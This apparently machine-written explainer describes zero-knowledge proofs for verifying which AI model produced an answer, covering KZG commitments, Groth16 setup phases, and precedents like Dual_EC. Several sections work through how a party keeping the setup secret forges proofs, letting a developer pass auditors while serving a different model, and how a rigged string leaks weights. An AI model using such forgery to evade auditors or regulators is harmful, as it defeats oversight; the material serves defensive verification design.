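# Trusted setup and reference strings in zero-knowledge proofs about large AI models

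## What does a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model show, and what is a reference string?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s, and blockchains brought it into wide use in the 2010s, mainly for private payments and for checking many transactions with one short proof. AI developers have since used it to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping secret the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

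Proof systems of this kind rely on a reference string, a set of public parameters that the prover and the verifier share. In several of the most efficient systems, someone has to compute the string from a secret number, and anyone who keeps a copy of that number can prove false statements. Cryptographers call this process a trusted setup because everyone who relies on the proofs trusts that someone destroyed the secret.

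### What the prover claims

A customer who sends a question to a hosted model cannot tell from the reply which model wrote it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes how the provider may route the request to a cheaper model, or someone with access to the server may tamper with the reply, and the text will still look competent. The customer could check by rerunning the model, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) says this is infeasible for large models, and customers lack the weights of closed models.

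An evaluator who has tested a model also cannot tell whether the provider serves that model to the public or a modified one, to which the test results no longer apply. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, governments and auditors need evidence about models that developers can supply without exposing weights, which are commercially valuable and sometimes a matter of national security. Here, an outside party is anyone who relies on a proof about a model without controlling the model, whether a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a foreign state.

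The cryptographic answer starts with a weight commitment, a short published fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. Write W for the weights, C_W for the commitment, x for the question, y for the answer and F for the computation that turns W and x into y. With each answer the provider then sends a proof of this claim:

> The prover knows weights W such that C_W is the commitment to W, and F(W, x) = y.

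*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) sets out this arrangement for commercial providers, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) follows it in FlashProve, a research prototype published that November. If the evaluator requires proofs against C_W during testing, and the customer later checks answers against the same C_W, both have dealt with the same weights.

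The proof does not show that y is true or that the model is safe. F is an idealised version of the model, and it can differ from what the provider's servers run. In FlashProve, for example, F uses integer arithmetic and no random sampling. F is public, so the proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture. The question x need not be public. In *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, an auditor may see only a hash of x, though the provider still reads x itself to answer it.

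The same method can prove other properties of a model, because F can be any computation on W. To prove a benchmark score, the provider chooses an F that runs the model on every benchmark question, marks the answers and outputs the total. Facts about training are harder to prove, since the private input then includes the training data or the training steps. *zkLoRA* (2025) aims to prove, without exposing parameters or data, that someone correctly carried out fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that a developer trained a model on authorised datasets, which matters in medicine and finance. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor learns nothing about a training checkpoint except a single value computed from it and a public set of text sequences. Two of the research groups at FAR.AI's workshop discussed proving how much computation a developer used in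 training, the kind of fact that an agreement between states to slow AI development might depend on.

### What a proof has to guarantee

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of proof systems by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), uses an everyday example to show where the guarantees come from. You want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour without saying which is red. She picks a favourite, hides both balls, brings out one at random and asks whether it is the favourite. If the balls differ, you always answer correctly. If they are identical, you can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince her, but she still does not know which ball is red.

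Cryptographers turn what happens in this game into exact requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement except with negligible probability, in practice about one in 2^100 or less. In *NanoZK*'s version of soundness for models, no provider with realistic computing power, even one that swaps the model or fabricates outputs, can get the verifier to accept an answer y that differs from F(W, x), except with negligible probability.

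Plain soundness is too weak for a claim about committed weights. A commitment may be only 32 bytes long, while a large model's weights run to hundreds of gigabytes, so an enormous number of different weight files share each possible commitment. Almost certainly, one of them produces whatever output y a cheating provider wants from input x. The statement "there exist weights that match C_W and give y" is therefore true for practically every y, and a proof of it would be worthless. Knowledge soundness requires that any prover who can produce an acceptable proof actually know the weights. Formally, an efficient algorithm called the extractor could recover W by running the prover and observing it. Since nobody can feasibly find two weight files with the same commitment, the weights the provider knows must be the ones it committed to.

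Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. The definition uses an imaginary simulator that does not have W. If the simulator can produce something that no efficient observer could tell from a real proof, then a real proof gives the observer nothing that was unavailable without W. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, lacks this property. Each of its proofs opens some positions of the committed data, and every proof uses the same commitment to the weights, so a provider who used it for a closed model would eventually reveal the model. *Sable* is therefore for models whose weights are already public, where a customer only wants to know that the provider ran the right one.

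Succinctness means that proofs are short and quick to check. Liang and colleagues define it as proof size and checking time growing only polylogarithmically, meaning no faster than some power of the logarithm of the computation's size. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof, sent as a single message, that a computation was done correctly, and a zk-SNARK also hides the private inputs. It is called an "argument" because soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Proof sizes vary widely. The proofs of *Sable* take 106 to 477 MiB, while those of Groth16, a popular system with a trusted setup, take three group elements, a couple of hundred bytes, however large the computation.

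### From a model to equations

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding is hard to express in algebra. The developer therefore first rounds the weights to integers, and the proof system works in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing (except by zero) always gives another number in the set. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder on division by p. For p = 11, 4 + 8 gives 1, and −1 is the same number as 10. Real systems use a p large enough that the sums inside a model never wrap around.

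An artificial neuron with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 2 and 3 computes 2·2 + (−1)·3 = 1. In the field with p = 11, −1 is written as 10, so the sum becomes 2·2 + 10·3 = 34, which leaves 1 after dividing by 11. A circuit is the whole computation written as equations like these. Steps that are not sums or products need extra values or lookup tables. For max(z, 0), which many models use, the prover supplies an extra value b. The equation b·(b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1, and further equations make b match the sign of z. For functions that are harder to write as equations, the circuit has lookup tables, which are fixed lists of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each pair it used is on the list.

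A large model yields an enormous number of equations, and the verifier cannot go through them one by one. The way out is to pack them all into polynomials. The neuron has two multiplications, 2·2 = 4 and 10·3 = 8. Let L be the polynomial that takes the left-hand factors as its values, so L(1) = 2 and L(2) = 10, and let R and O do the same for the right-hand factors and the outputs. In the field with p = 11 this gives L = 8X + 5, R = X + 1 and O = 4X. Both multiplications are correct exactly when L·R − O is zero at X = 1 and at X = 2, and that is the case exactly when some polynomial Q satisfies

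> L(X)·R(X) − O(X) = Q(X)·(X − 1)(X − 2).

Here Q is the constant 8. The verifier now needs only one random number r. For r = 5, the left side is 1·6 − 9, which is 8, and the right side is 8·4·3, which is also 8. If the prover had lied about either product, no permissible Q would make the two sides the same polynomial. Different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, so the lie would go undetected for at most 2 of the 11 possible values of r. In a field with about 2^254 elements and a circuit of 2^30 multiplications, the chance of missing a lie is about one in 2^223. Similar identities tie the outputs of one step to the inputs of the next, the weights to C_W, and the start and end of the computation to x and y.

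This works only if the prover cannot change L, R, O and Q after seeing r. A polynomial commitment prevents such changes. It is a short value that fixes a polynomial and lets its owner prove what the polynomial equals at a chosen point. Liang and colleagues call combining polynomial identities with polynomial commitments the mainstream way to build zk-SNARKs. The choice of commitment scheme largely determines how long the proofs are and whether the system needs a trusted setup.

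One family of commitments uses hash functions, which turn any data into a short digest such that nobody can find two inputs with the same digest. The prover hashes each block of data, then hashes the digests in pairs, repeating until one digest remains, called the Merkle root. To reveal one block among 2^30, the prover sends that block and 30 digests, which total under a kilobyte. *NanoZK* fixes a model's identity with a Merkle root over its weights. To commit to a polynomial in this way, the prover evaluates it at many more points than its degree requires and hashes the table of values. The verifier then spot-checks entries. The only parameter is the choice of hash function, which contains no secret.

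Another family uses groups in which it is easy to compute g^a from a number a but infeasible to recover a from g^a. *zkLLMPoT* assigns a fixed group element to each position in a row of numbers. To commit to the row, the prover raises each element to the number in its position, multiplies the results together, and multiplies by h^ρ, where h is another fixed element and ρ is a fresh random number. Without h^ρ, anyone who guessed the row could check the guess against the commitment. The best-known polynomial commitment in this family is KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. A KZG commitment is a single group element regardless of the polynomial's degree, but the scheme needs a structured reference string.

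So far the verifier has had to send r, so a provider cannot attach a finished proof to each answer. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this exchange by having the prover compute r as a hash of the statement and all the commitments made so far. Changing any commitment changes r unpredictably, so the prover cannot choose the polynomials to suit r. The verifier recomputes the hash to check r. A cheating prover can still try many altered commitments offline and unseen, so designers want the chance of a false proof passing to be around one in 2^100, whereas one in a million would be enough for the coloured balls.

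### One proof from start to finish

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Suppose a provider uses FlashProve to serve this model.

During setup, before any proof is made, the designers of the proof system fix the circuit, meaning the architecture, the rounding rules and the lookup tables. The verifier gets a verifying key, which is a short description of the circuit that it uses to check proofs. Someone has to make sure that the key describes the right circuit. In *Sable*, a registry publishes a digest of every constant outside the weights, and since the weights are open, anyone can recompute the digest from the released files. If the proof system requires a structured reference string, that string must also exist before proving starts, because the prover and the verifier both compute with it. The provider should not be the only party that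 helps make it.

The provider then commits to the weights. Help Net Security reports that this takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5 MB file. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat the step. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a later design for commercial services, the weights are fixed at publication, before any proof's random challenges exist, so a provider cannot tailor them to a challenge.

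For each request, the provider runs the model and records every intermediate value. It commits to that record, derives the challenges by hashing, and opens the commitments at the points the challenges determine. For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the proof is 18.78 MB. The model's weights, in the four-bit version Anthropic used, would take up about 200 GB, roughly ten thousand times as much.

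The customer checks the proof using the commitment, the question and the answer. The check takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, needs neither the weights nor a graphics card, and returns yes or no. An evaluator can run the same check during testing. According to Infobae, Anthropic also envisions using these proofs to show that somebody carried out a safety analysis with a specific model, and to support regulators who require providers to serve only approved models.

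### Common, uniform and structured reference strings

In 1988 Manuel Blum, Paul Feldman and Silvio Micali showed that a prover and a verifier who share a string of random bits can carry out a zero-knowledge proof without interacting. Without a shared string, non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs are possible only for trivially easy statements, unless the parties treat a hash function as an ideal source of randomness.

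In the broad sense, a common reference string is any string that both parties use and that is drawn from an agreed probability distribution. If the distribution is uniform, so the string looks random, it is called a uniform reference string, and nobody needs a secret to make one. *SoK*, a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, gives the example of two group elements g and h. There is always some number τ with g^τ = h, and anyone who knew it could break the schemes that rely on g and h. But if g and h are hashes of a public constant, anyone can repeat the hashing and check that nobody used τ to make them, so nobody knows τ even though it exists.

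A structured reference string has a pattern inside it. The usual one is called powers of tau: a sequence of group elements

> g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³), … , g^(τ^k)

for a single secret number τ, the setup secret, also known as the trapdoor or toxic waste. A toy version fits in the numbers modulo 23, with g = 2, whose exponents behave like the field with p = 11. For τ = 4 the powers τ, τ² and τ³ are 4, 5 and 9, and the string is 16, 9, 6. Now a prover who has seen only the string wants to commit to the polynomial f(X) = X² + 2X + 3. The prover computes 2³·16²·9 modulo 23, which is 9. And 9 is indeed g^f(4), since f(4) = 27, which leaves 5, and 2⁵ = 32 leaves 9. The prover has evaluated the polynomial, in hidden form, at a point it does not know. This is a KZG commitment, and the reason why it can be so small.

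The same pattern explains why hashing cannot produce the string. A hash can produce a random-looking group element, which will be g^τ for some unknown τ. The next entry must then be g^(τ²) for the same τ, and computing it from g and g^τ alone is a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible in the groups they use. A second hash would produce the right element only by chance. So whoever makes the string has to use τ, either whole or, as people do in practice, in shares held by many participants. The string is safe to publish because, under a standard assumption, nobody can work back from it to τ.

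Wang and colleagues observe that the research community has never settled on consistent terms. They use "common reference string" (CRS) for the whole class, including both uniform and structured strings. Other authors use "CRS" only for structured strings, and some expand it as "common random string", which means the uniform kind. A reader who finds "CRS" in the specification of a proof system therefore has to check whether making the string required anyone to know a secret.

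A proof system is transparent if generating its reference string involves no secret that must be destroyed. Otherwise, the string comes from a trusted setup, and an event at which many people carry out a setup together is called a ceremony. Some setups are circuit-specific, so their output works for only one circuit. A universal string works for every circuit up to a size limit. If a string is updatable, anyone can later add fresh secret randomness to it and give a publicly checkable proof that they did so.

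Wang and colleagues consider transparent setups clearly better for security. They say people still use secrets because systems with circuit-specific trusted setups have the smallest proofs and the fastest proving and checking, and the setup only has to be done once. The maker of a structured string can attach a proof that it has the right form, but can't prove that they deleted τ afterwards, since digital data can always be copied. The only exception Wang and colleagues know of needs quantum computation and special conditions. With ordinary computers, users have to trust the people who made the string that nobody kept τ.

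## What can someone who keeps the setup secret do?

Someone who keeps the setup secret can open a KZG commitment to any value. Proofs that use KZG consist mostly of commitments and openings, so that person can also produce an acceptable proof of any statement, true or false. The forgery takes one division that an honest prover cannot do.

### Opening a KZG commitment

Papers on KZG usually write the group additively, with aG in place of g^a. For a setup secret t, the string is then

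> G, tG, t²G, … , t^k G.

In this notation the commitment to a polynomial p(X) of degree at most k is the sum of the entries times its coefficients, C = p(t)G. Later the verifier picks a point z. The prover replies with v = p(z) and has to show that v is right. School algebra supplies the method: X − z divides p(X) − v without remainder exactly when p(z) = v. An honest prover can therefore compute

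> q(X) = (p(X) − v) / (X − z)

and send the opening π = q(t)G, made from the string in the same way as C.

For an honest prover, p(t) − v = q(t)(t − z). The verifier has these numbers only in hidden form, as C, π and tG. It can add and subtract hidden numbers, but to compare the two sides it must multiply two of them, and ordinary groups offer no way to do that. KZG therefore uses groups with a pairing, a function e for which e(aG, bG) = e(G, G)^(ab). The result lies in a different group, so a pairing multiplies hidden numbers only once, and nobody can use it to extend the string. The verifier accepts if

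> e(C − vG, G) = e(π, tG − zG).

This check needs only G and tG from the string, even if k is in the billions. Most real systems take the two inputs of the pairing from two different groups, but the algebra is the same.

This toy example uses plain numbers modulo 101 in place of group elements, so 52 means 52G and nothing is hidden. With the secret t = 7, the reference string is 1, 7, 49. The commitment to p(X) = X² + 3 is 49 + 3 = 52. The true value at z = 2 is 7, and the quotient is (X² − 4)/(X − 2) = X + 2, so the opening is 7 + 2 = 9. The verifier checks that 52 − 7 equals 9·(7 − 2). Both are 45, so it accepts.

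### Forging an opening

Now suppose the prover wants to convince the verifier that p(2) is 50. Dividing X² + 3 − 50 by X − 2 leaves a remainder of −43, so the opening would have to include the term −43/(t − 2) times G. The string has entries for 1, t and t² but none for 1/(t − 2). Computing any element of that form from the string alone is the strong Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

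A forger who knows that t is 7 can divide by 5. Modulo 101, this means multiplying by 81, because 5·81 = 405, which leaves a remainder of 1. The forger subtracts 50 from the commitment, 52, to get 2, then multiplies by 81 to get 162, which leaves 61. The verifier computes 61·5 = 305, which leaves 2. This matches 52 − 50 = 2, so the verifier accepts.

The forger computed the proof from 52 and t, without using p. In a real group, the same step is π = (C − vG)/(t − z), and anyone who has t can use it to forge a proof for a commitment that somebody else published.

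The verifier cannot tell 61 from an honest opening, because only one group element passes the check for given C, z and v. In fact, 61 is an honest opening of a different polynomial, 61X + 29. That polynomial also equals 52 at X = 7, so it has the same commitment, and it equals 50 at X = 2. Many polynomials share each commitment, and KZG is safe only because nobody can find two of them without knowing t. Anyone who did could subtract one from the other and solve for t. Here the difference is X² − 61X − 26, which is zero at 7 and 54, and checking both against the string shows which one is the secret.

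Opening the same commitment at the same point to both 7 and 50 would expose the forger. This rarely happens in practice because the point in a SNARK is a hash of the statement and the prover's commitments, so each new proof opens the weight commitment at a different point.

Forging a complete proof takes little more work. In the neuron circuit above, the verifier checked that L(r)·R(r) − O(r) = Q(r)·(r − 1)(r − 2) at one random point r. A forger can send random group elements as the commitments to L, R, O and Q, hash them to get r, make up three of the four values, solve for the fourth and forge the four openings. An honest prover mixes random numbers into its polynomials to hide the private inputs, so its commitments and opened values look random too. The forger does not need the weights or a graphics card, and forging a proof about a trillion-parameter model takes no longer than forging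 one about a single neuron if the proofs have the same number of openings. Wang and colleagues write that knowing the trapdoor undermines the binding property of KZG, and with it the soundness of every SNARK that uses the commitment.

### False claims about a model

A developer that generated the string alone and kept t can have an evaluator test a careful, expensive model, then publish C_W, the commitment to that model's weights. It can answer customers from a cheaper model, or write the replies by hand, and attach to each reply a proof that the committed weights produced it. With a suitable circuit, it can also produce false proofs that a model achieved any benchmark score, that the developer trained only on authorised data, or that a training run stayed under a limit agreed between states. All these proofs pass, and running more checks does not help, because the verifier's software is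 working correctly.

C_W is public, so a rival company or a foreign intelligence service that holds t can also forge a proof that the developer's model gave an answer it never gave, such as instructions for a weapon. The developer could say that the proof is forged, but it could say the same about a genuine proof that embarrassed it, so a leak of t makes genuine proofs less useful as evidence. This includes proofs made before the leak, because a proof carries no date and nobody can tell an earlier one from a later forgery unless somebody recorded it before the leak. The risks are the same whether the holder kept t, stole it or computed it from the string with a quantum computer. Because of these risks, organisers of ceremonies split the secret among many people.

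### Why the trapdoor has to exist

Zero knowledge prevents a non-interactive proof system from staying sound when a cheat makes the reference string. The definition of zero knowledge requires a simulator that can produce convincing proofs without the private input. In an interactive proof, the simulator can rewind the verifier and try again. A non-interactive proof is a single message, so the simulator needs some other advantage over a cheating prover, who could otherwise forge proofs the same way. Its advantage is that it makes the reference string and so knows the trapdoor. *Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs* (Groth, Kohlweiss and colleagues, 2018) describes the trapdoor as a tool for a hypothetical simulator that a real party could use to subvert the system. According to the paper, the hidden structure also keeps the size of the string and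 the prover's work proportional to the size of the circuit.

Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, call a system subversion-sound if nobody can prove a false statement, even with a reference string they made themselves. They prove that no system can have both this property and ordinary zero knowledge, except for statements so easy that the verifier can check them without a proof.

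Suppose a system had both subversion soundness and zero knowledge. You could then find out whether a statement is true without a prover's help, by running the simulator to make a string and a proof of the statement, then checking the proof. If the statement is true, the check passes, because a real proof would pass and zero knowledge means that no efficient test can tell the simulator's string and proof from real ones. If the statement is false, the check fails, because subversion soundness means that nobody can produce a passing proof of a false statement, even with a string they made themselves.

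Claims about committed weights need knowledge soundness, and the same argument applies to it. The simulator makes passing proofs without the weights. If knowledge soundness still held with a rigged string, anyone could run the extractor on the simulator and get matching weights from only the commitment, the question and the answer, so every weight commitment would reveal its model.

The theorem does not apply to transparent systems because their security proofs treat a hash function as an ideal source of random numbers. The simulator in these proofs chooses the hash function's outputs, which no real person can do with a fixed public function. Fuchsbauer, in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, calls a proof of this sort a security heuristic. Transparent systems therefore avoid the trapdoor but rely on a different assumption.

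### A string that exposes the weights

One way to guard against a dishonest prover is to let the verifier generate the reference string. This was done in zero-knowledge contingent payments, where a seller offers information for bitcoin and first proves that an encrypted file contains it. Because the seller would gain from a false proof, the buyer generated the parameters. Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, showed that a dishonest buyer could rig them and learn part of the information without paying. They demonstrated the attack on the sale of a Sudoku solution, and according to Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments*, their code worked against the original seller program without any changes to it. The seller's program assumed that the string had the right structure. Electric Coin Company's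 *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* adds that it also failed to check that certain entries were not zero.

The neuron's weights, 2 and −1 (which is 10 in that field), are the values of L at X = 1 and X = 2. To hide them, the prover adds a random multiple of (X − 1)(X − 2) to L before committing, which changes the commitment but not the values at those two points. If a dishonest auditor makes the string with t = 1, the random multiple is zero there, whatever random number the prover chose, and the commitment L(t)G is 2G, the first weight times G. In a real group the auditor can't read the 2 directly from the commitment, but if the developer has rounded its weights to four bits, there are only 16 possibilities, and the auditor can try them all.

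A string without the proper pattern can leak more. Suppose the prover commits to a row of weights by multiplying each weight by its own entry in the string and adding the results. If the auditor supplies G, 16G, 256G and so on, four-bit weights of 2 and 10 give 2G + 160G = 162G, and the base-16 digits of 162 are the weights. With fifteen weights in the row, the number multiplying G is below 2^60, and a standard method finds it in about 2^30 steps, which one computer can easily do.

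The prover can defend itself by checking the string before using it. In a proper string, each entry is t times the one before, and a pairing can test this. If the entries are S₀ = G, S₁, S₂ and so on, the prover checks that e(S₂, G) = e(S₁, S₁), then that e(S₃, G) = e(S₂, S₁), and so on to the end. In the toy string, the first check is 49·1 = 7·7. The auditor's G, 16G, 256G, … also passes, because it is a proper string of powers of 16. The fault is in using it for the wrong purpose. A system that needs one entry per weight has to derive those entries from the powers, or check them against the powers, so that the auditor cannot choose them freely. The prover must also reject a t like 1 that cancels the random multiple, by testing that the entry for (t − 1)(t − 2) is not zero.

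Fuchsbauer proved that such checks are enough for several of the best-known SNARKs, including Groth16. The prover verifies the string once, and its proofs are then zero-knowledge even if the string's maker was malicious. Pinocchio, the system behind the Sudoku sale, needed four extra group elements in its string before the prover could check it.

The argument that these checks protect the prover rests on Fuchsbauer's assumption that nobody can output G, tG and t²G without knowing t. Under that assumption, a maker whose string passes the check must know t, and anyone who knows t can simulate proofs without the private input. Since the maker could have written every proof it receives, it learns nothing new from them. The prover's privacy thus depends on the same trapdoor that breaks soundness. For Groth16, simulation requires a second secret besides t, which the security proof must also extract.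 Assumptions about what an attacker must know are generally strong, but this one is weaker than the one Bellare and colleagues had used, and Fuchsbauer shows that it holds against attackers who use the group only through its basic operations. Bellare and colleagues had already built a system that is sound under an honest string and zero-knowledge under any string, and by their impossibility theorem no zero-knowledge system can do better.

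They also tried giving up some privacy to get soundness under any string. This is possible if the prover settles for witness indistinguishability, which means that a verifier cannot tell which of two valid private inputs the prover used. Fuchsbauer points out that this property guarantees nothing when there is only one valid input, as with a Sudoku. It also does little for a closed model, because a weight commitment is designed so that nobody can find a second set of weights that matches it.

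Because of Fuchsbauer's result, an auditor of an AI model can make its own string and keep t secret from the developer. The developer checks the string once, which is slow for a long string, and then sends proofs. The developer cannot forge them because it does not know t, and its check of the string assures it that they do not expose the weights. Two rival states could each do the same for the proofs they receive. But the auditor could forge proofs itself, so proofs made with its string convince only the auditor, not customers or a court. A developer with many verifiers would have to make a new commitment to its weights under each one's string. A string for the general public has to come from a process that the public can trust.

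### Two precedents for distrust

Cryptographers worry about public parameters partly because one set turned out to be rigged. Dual_EC is a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and adopted as a standard by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its parameters include two points P and Q on an elliptic curve, where P = dQ for some number d. From a secret state s, the generator outputs most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to compute its next state. An observer who sees the output can guess the missing digits and recover sQ. Most people can't get any further, but anyone who knows d can multiply sQ by it to get sP, and then predict everything the generator produces from then on.

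Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the danger in 2007. According to Bellare and colleagues, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that Dual_EC was part of an effort to subvert standards, and Reuters reported that the agency had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely sold software library. In 2014 researchers demonstrated that whoever held the backdoor could use it to break TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The same risk applies to a trusted setup, since d is a trapdoor of the same kind as t. The designers of Dual_EC could have avoided the trapdoor by hashing a public phrase to make P and Q, but a structured string can't be made that way.

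The other precedent, which ended better, is the set of elliptic curves of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b that NIST adopted in 2000. They now protect much of the web's traffic. To rule out a rigged b, the standard derived it by hashing a published seed. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them, and someone who knew of a secret weakness could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The best explanation of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, who remembered hashing something like a joking request for a raise but not its wording. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original wording.

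In under half an hour, an internal Claude model found the source of the seeds for the curves over prime fields, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The seeds came from lrand48, an ordinary random number generator in the C programming language, which somebody had started from the computer's clock. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the clue was that the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero in several seeds, as it always is in lrand48's output. The model ran the generator backwards to its starting point and recovered ten clock times, all between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

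Some details remain unexplained, including one seed and how the NSA chose the base points of several curves. Still, an ordinary procedure that anyone can repeat leaves far less room for a rigged choice. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats the matter as settled and quotes Valsorda, who checked the result, as now preferring these curves to their main rival. Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves, but the doubt lasted a quarter century and, according to Cook, held back adoption.

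The same kind of investigation could never clear a structured reference string, because repeating the steps that produced t would give the investigator t, and with it the power to forge proofs. Repeating the NSA's steps to find where a seed came from is harmless because the seed is public. Generating t with a clock and lrand48 would be insecure. The generator has only 48 bits of internal state, so an attacker could try every possible state, or far fewer after guessing the date, and recognise the right t by multiplying it by G and comparing the result with the published string.

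## Why do some proof systems need a new setup for every circuit, and how does a universal string avoid it?

A string of plain powers, G, tG, t²G and so on, contains nothing about any particular circuit. Some proof systems add entries that depend on the circuit. The best known is Groth16, which accounts for most of the ceremonies that Wang and colleagues list. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) introduced it. Its string mixes the circuit's own polynomials with several further secrets, so it fits only that circuit, and a developer that changes the circuit needs a new setup. Universal systems such as PLONK don't use these entries, but their proofs are longer and the prover does more work.

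### How Groth16 ties its string to one circuit

Take the neuron from the first section again, with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 2 and 3, in the field with 11 elements, where −1 is 10. Cryptographers call each value in a circuit a wire. The neuron's wires are the weights w₁ and w₂, the inputs x₁ and x₂, the output y and the first product, o. Two multiplications connect them:

> w₁·x₁ = o
>
> w₂·x₂ = y − o

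Written out wire by wire, the polynomials L, R and O for the left-hand factors, right-hand factors and outputs are

> L = w₁(2 − X) + w₂(X − 1)
>
> R = x₁(2 − X) + x₂(X − 1)
>
> O = o(3 − 2X) + y(X − 1)

The values of the wires change with each question, but the polynomials that multiply them stay the same because they describe how the circuit is wired. For example, w₁ is multiplied by 2 − X, which is 1 at X = 1 and 0 at X = 2 because w₁ enters the first multiplication and not the second.

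The identity L·R − O = Q·Z, where Z = (X − 1)(X − 2), does not guarantee that the prover used the same value for a wire everywhere it appears. In a real model, the output of one neuron is an input to many others, and a cheating prover could compute an output of 4 and then feed 9 into the next layer.

Groth16 uses the string to prevent this. The setup draws four secrets besides t: α, β, γ and δ. For each wire, it adds β times the wire's polynomial in L, α times its polynomial in R, and its polynomial in O, then evaluates the sum at t. It divides the result by δ for private wires and by γ for public wires, here x₁, x₂ and y, and publishes it as a single group element. So the entry for w₁ is β(2 − t)/δ times G, and the entry for o is (3 − 2t)/δ times G. To set o to 4, a prover has to multiply its whole entry by 4, and the same 4 then applies wherever the wire appears.

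A Groth16 proof consists of three group elements, A, B and C. Without the random numbers that hide the private inputs, they are these multiples of G:

> A = α + L(t)
>
> B = β + R(t)
>
> C = (S + Q(t)·Z(t)) / δ

Here S is the total of the private wires' sums, each multiplied by the wire's value. The verifier computes the same kind of total, P, from the published entries of the public wires. It then uses pairings to check that

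> A·B = αβ + γP + δC.

Multiplying out the left side gives αβ + βL + αR + L·R, and L·R equals O + Q·Z. Apart from αβ and Q·Z, this leaves βL + αR + O, which equals the total of the wires' sums if the prover gave each wire one value.

For a small example, work modulo 11 and let t = 4, α = 3, β = 2, γ = 1 and δ = 7. Then L(t) = 4 and R(t) = 5, so A and B are both 7, and their product is 49 ≡ 5. The public entries are 5 for x₁, 9 for x₂ and 3 for y, so P = 2·5 + 3·9 + 1·3 = 40 ≡ 7. C is 2. The right side is 6 + 7 + 14 = 27 ≡ 5, which matches the product of A and B, so the verifier accepts.

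Suppose the developer adds a third multiplication that also uses w₁. The polynomial for w₁ now has to be 1 at two places instead of one, so the prover needs β times a different polynomial, evaluated at t and divided by δ, which is not in the string. The string can't include β/δ, βt/δ, βt²/δ and so on as separate entries, because a prover could combine them to build any L, R and O and ignore the wiring. The entries that prevent cheating therefore work only for the circuit they were made for.

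### A general phase and a circuit phase

Different circuits can still share part of the Groth16 setup. The ceremonies that Wang and colleagues found all follow variants of a protocol by Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, which splits this setup into two phases. In Phase 1, which is shared, participants produce the powers of t, the same powers multiplied by α, and the same powers multiplied by β. Phase 2 is specific to each circuit.

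Anyone can turn the output of phase 1 into the sums for a particular circuit. For instance, β(2 − t)G equals 2βG − βtG, and βG and βtG are both public after phase 1. Phase 2 starts from these sums with γ and δ both equal to 1, and γ stays at 1. Each participant then picks a random number, multiplies δ by it, divides by it both the private wires' entries and the entries that the prover uses for Q·Z, and destroys the number.

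δ stops a cheating prover from using the loose pieces from phase 1, which are public. Because the verifier multiplies C by δ, the prover can only build C from entries that phase 2 has already divided by δ.

It also means that either of two secrets can break the system. Someone who knows δ can forge proofs for that one circuit, while someone who knows t can forge proofs for every circuit built on the same phase 1. The string contains Z(t)/δ times G, so a forger who knows t can compute Z(t), divide by it to get 1/δ times G, and use that to make any C it needs. A developer could therefore start from a well-known phase 1 with many independent contributors, run phase 2 alone, keep δ, and forge proofs about its own model.

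Many projects share phase 1. At least fifteen ceremonies in the list by Wang and colleagues start from the same point, the 54th contribution to a public series called Perpetual Powers of Tau. But each still had to recruit its own participants for phase 2. MACI, a voting system, did this three times, for three versions of its software. ZKP2P, a payment service, also held three ceremonies, with 25, 8 and 17 contributions. Contributing is harder for large circuits. For DeGate, a cryptocurrency exchange, each phase 2 contribution involved 370 GB of data and took 14 hours, and the ceremony had five contributions.

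### Which changes to a model need a new phase 2?

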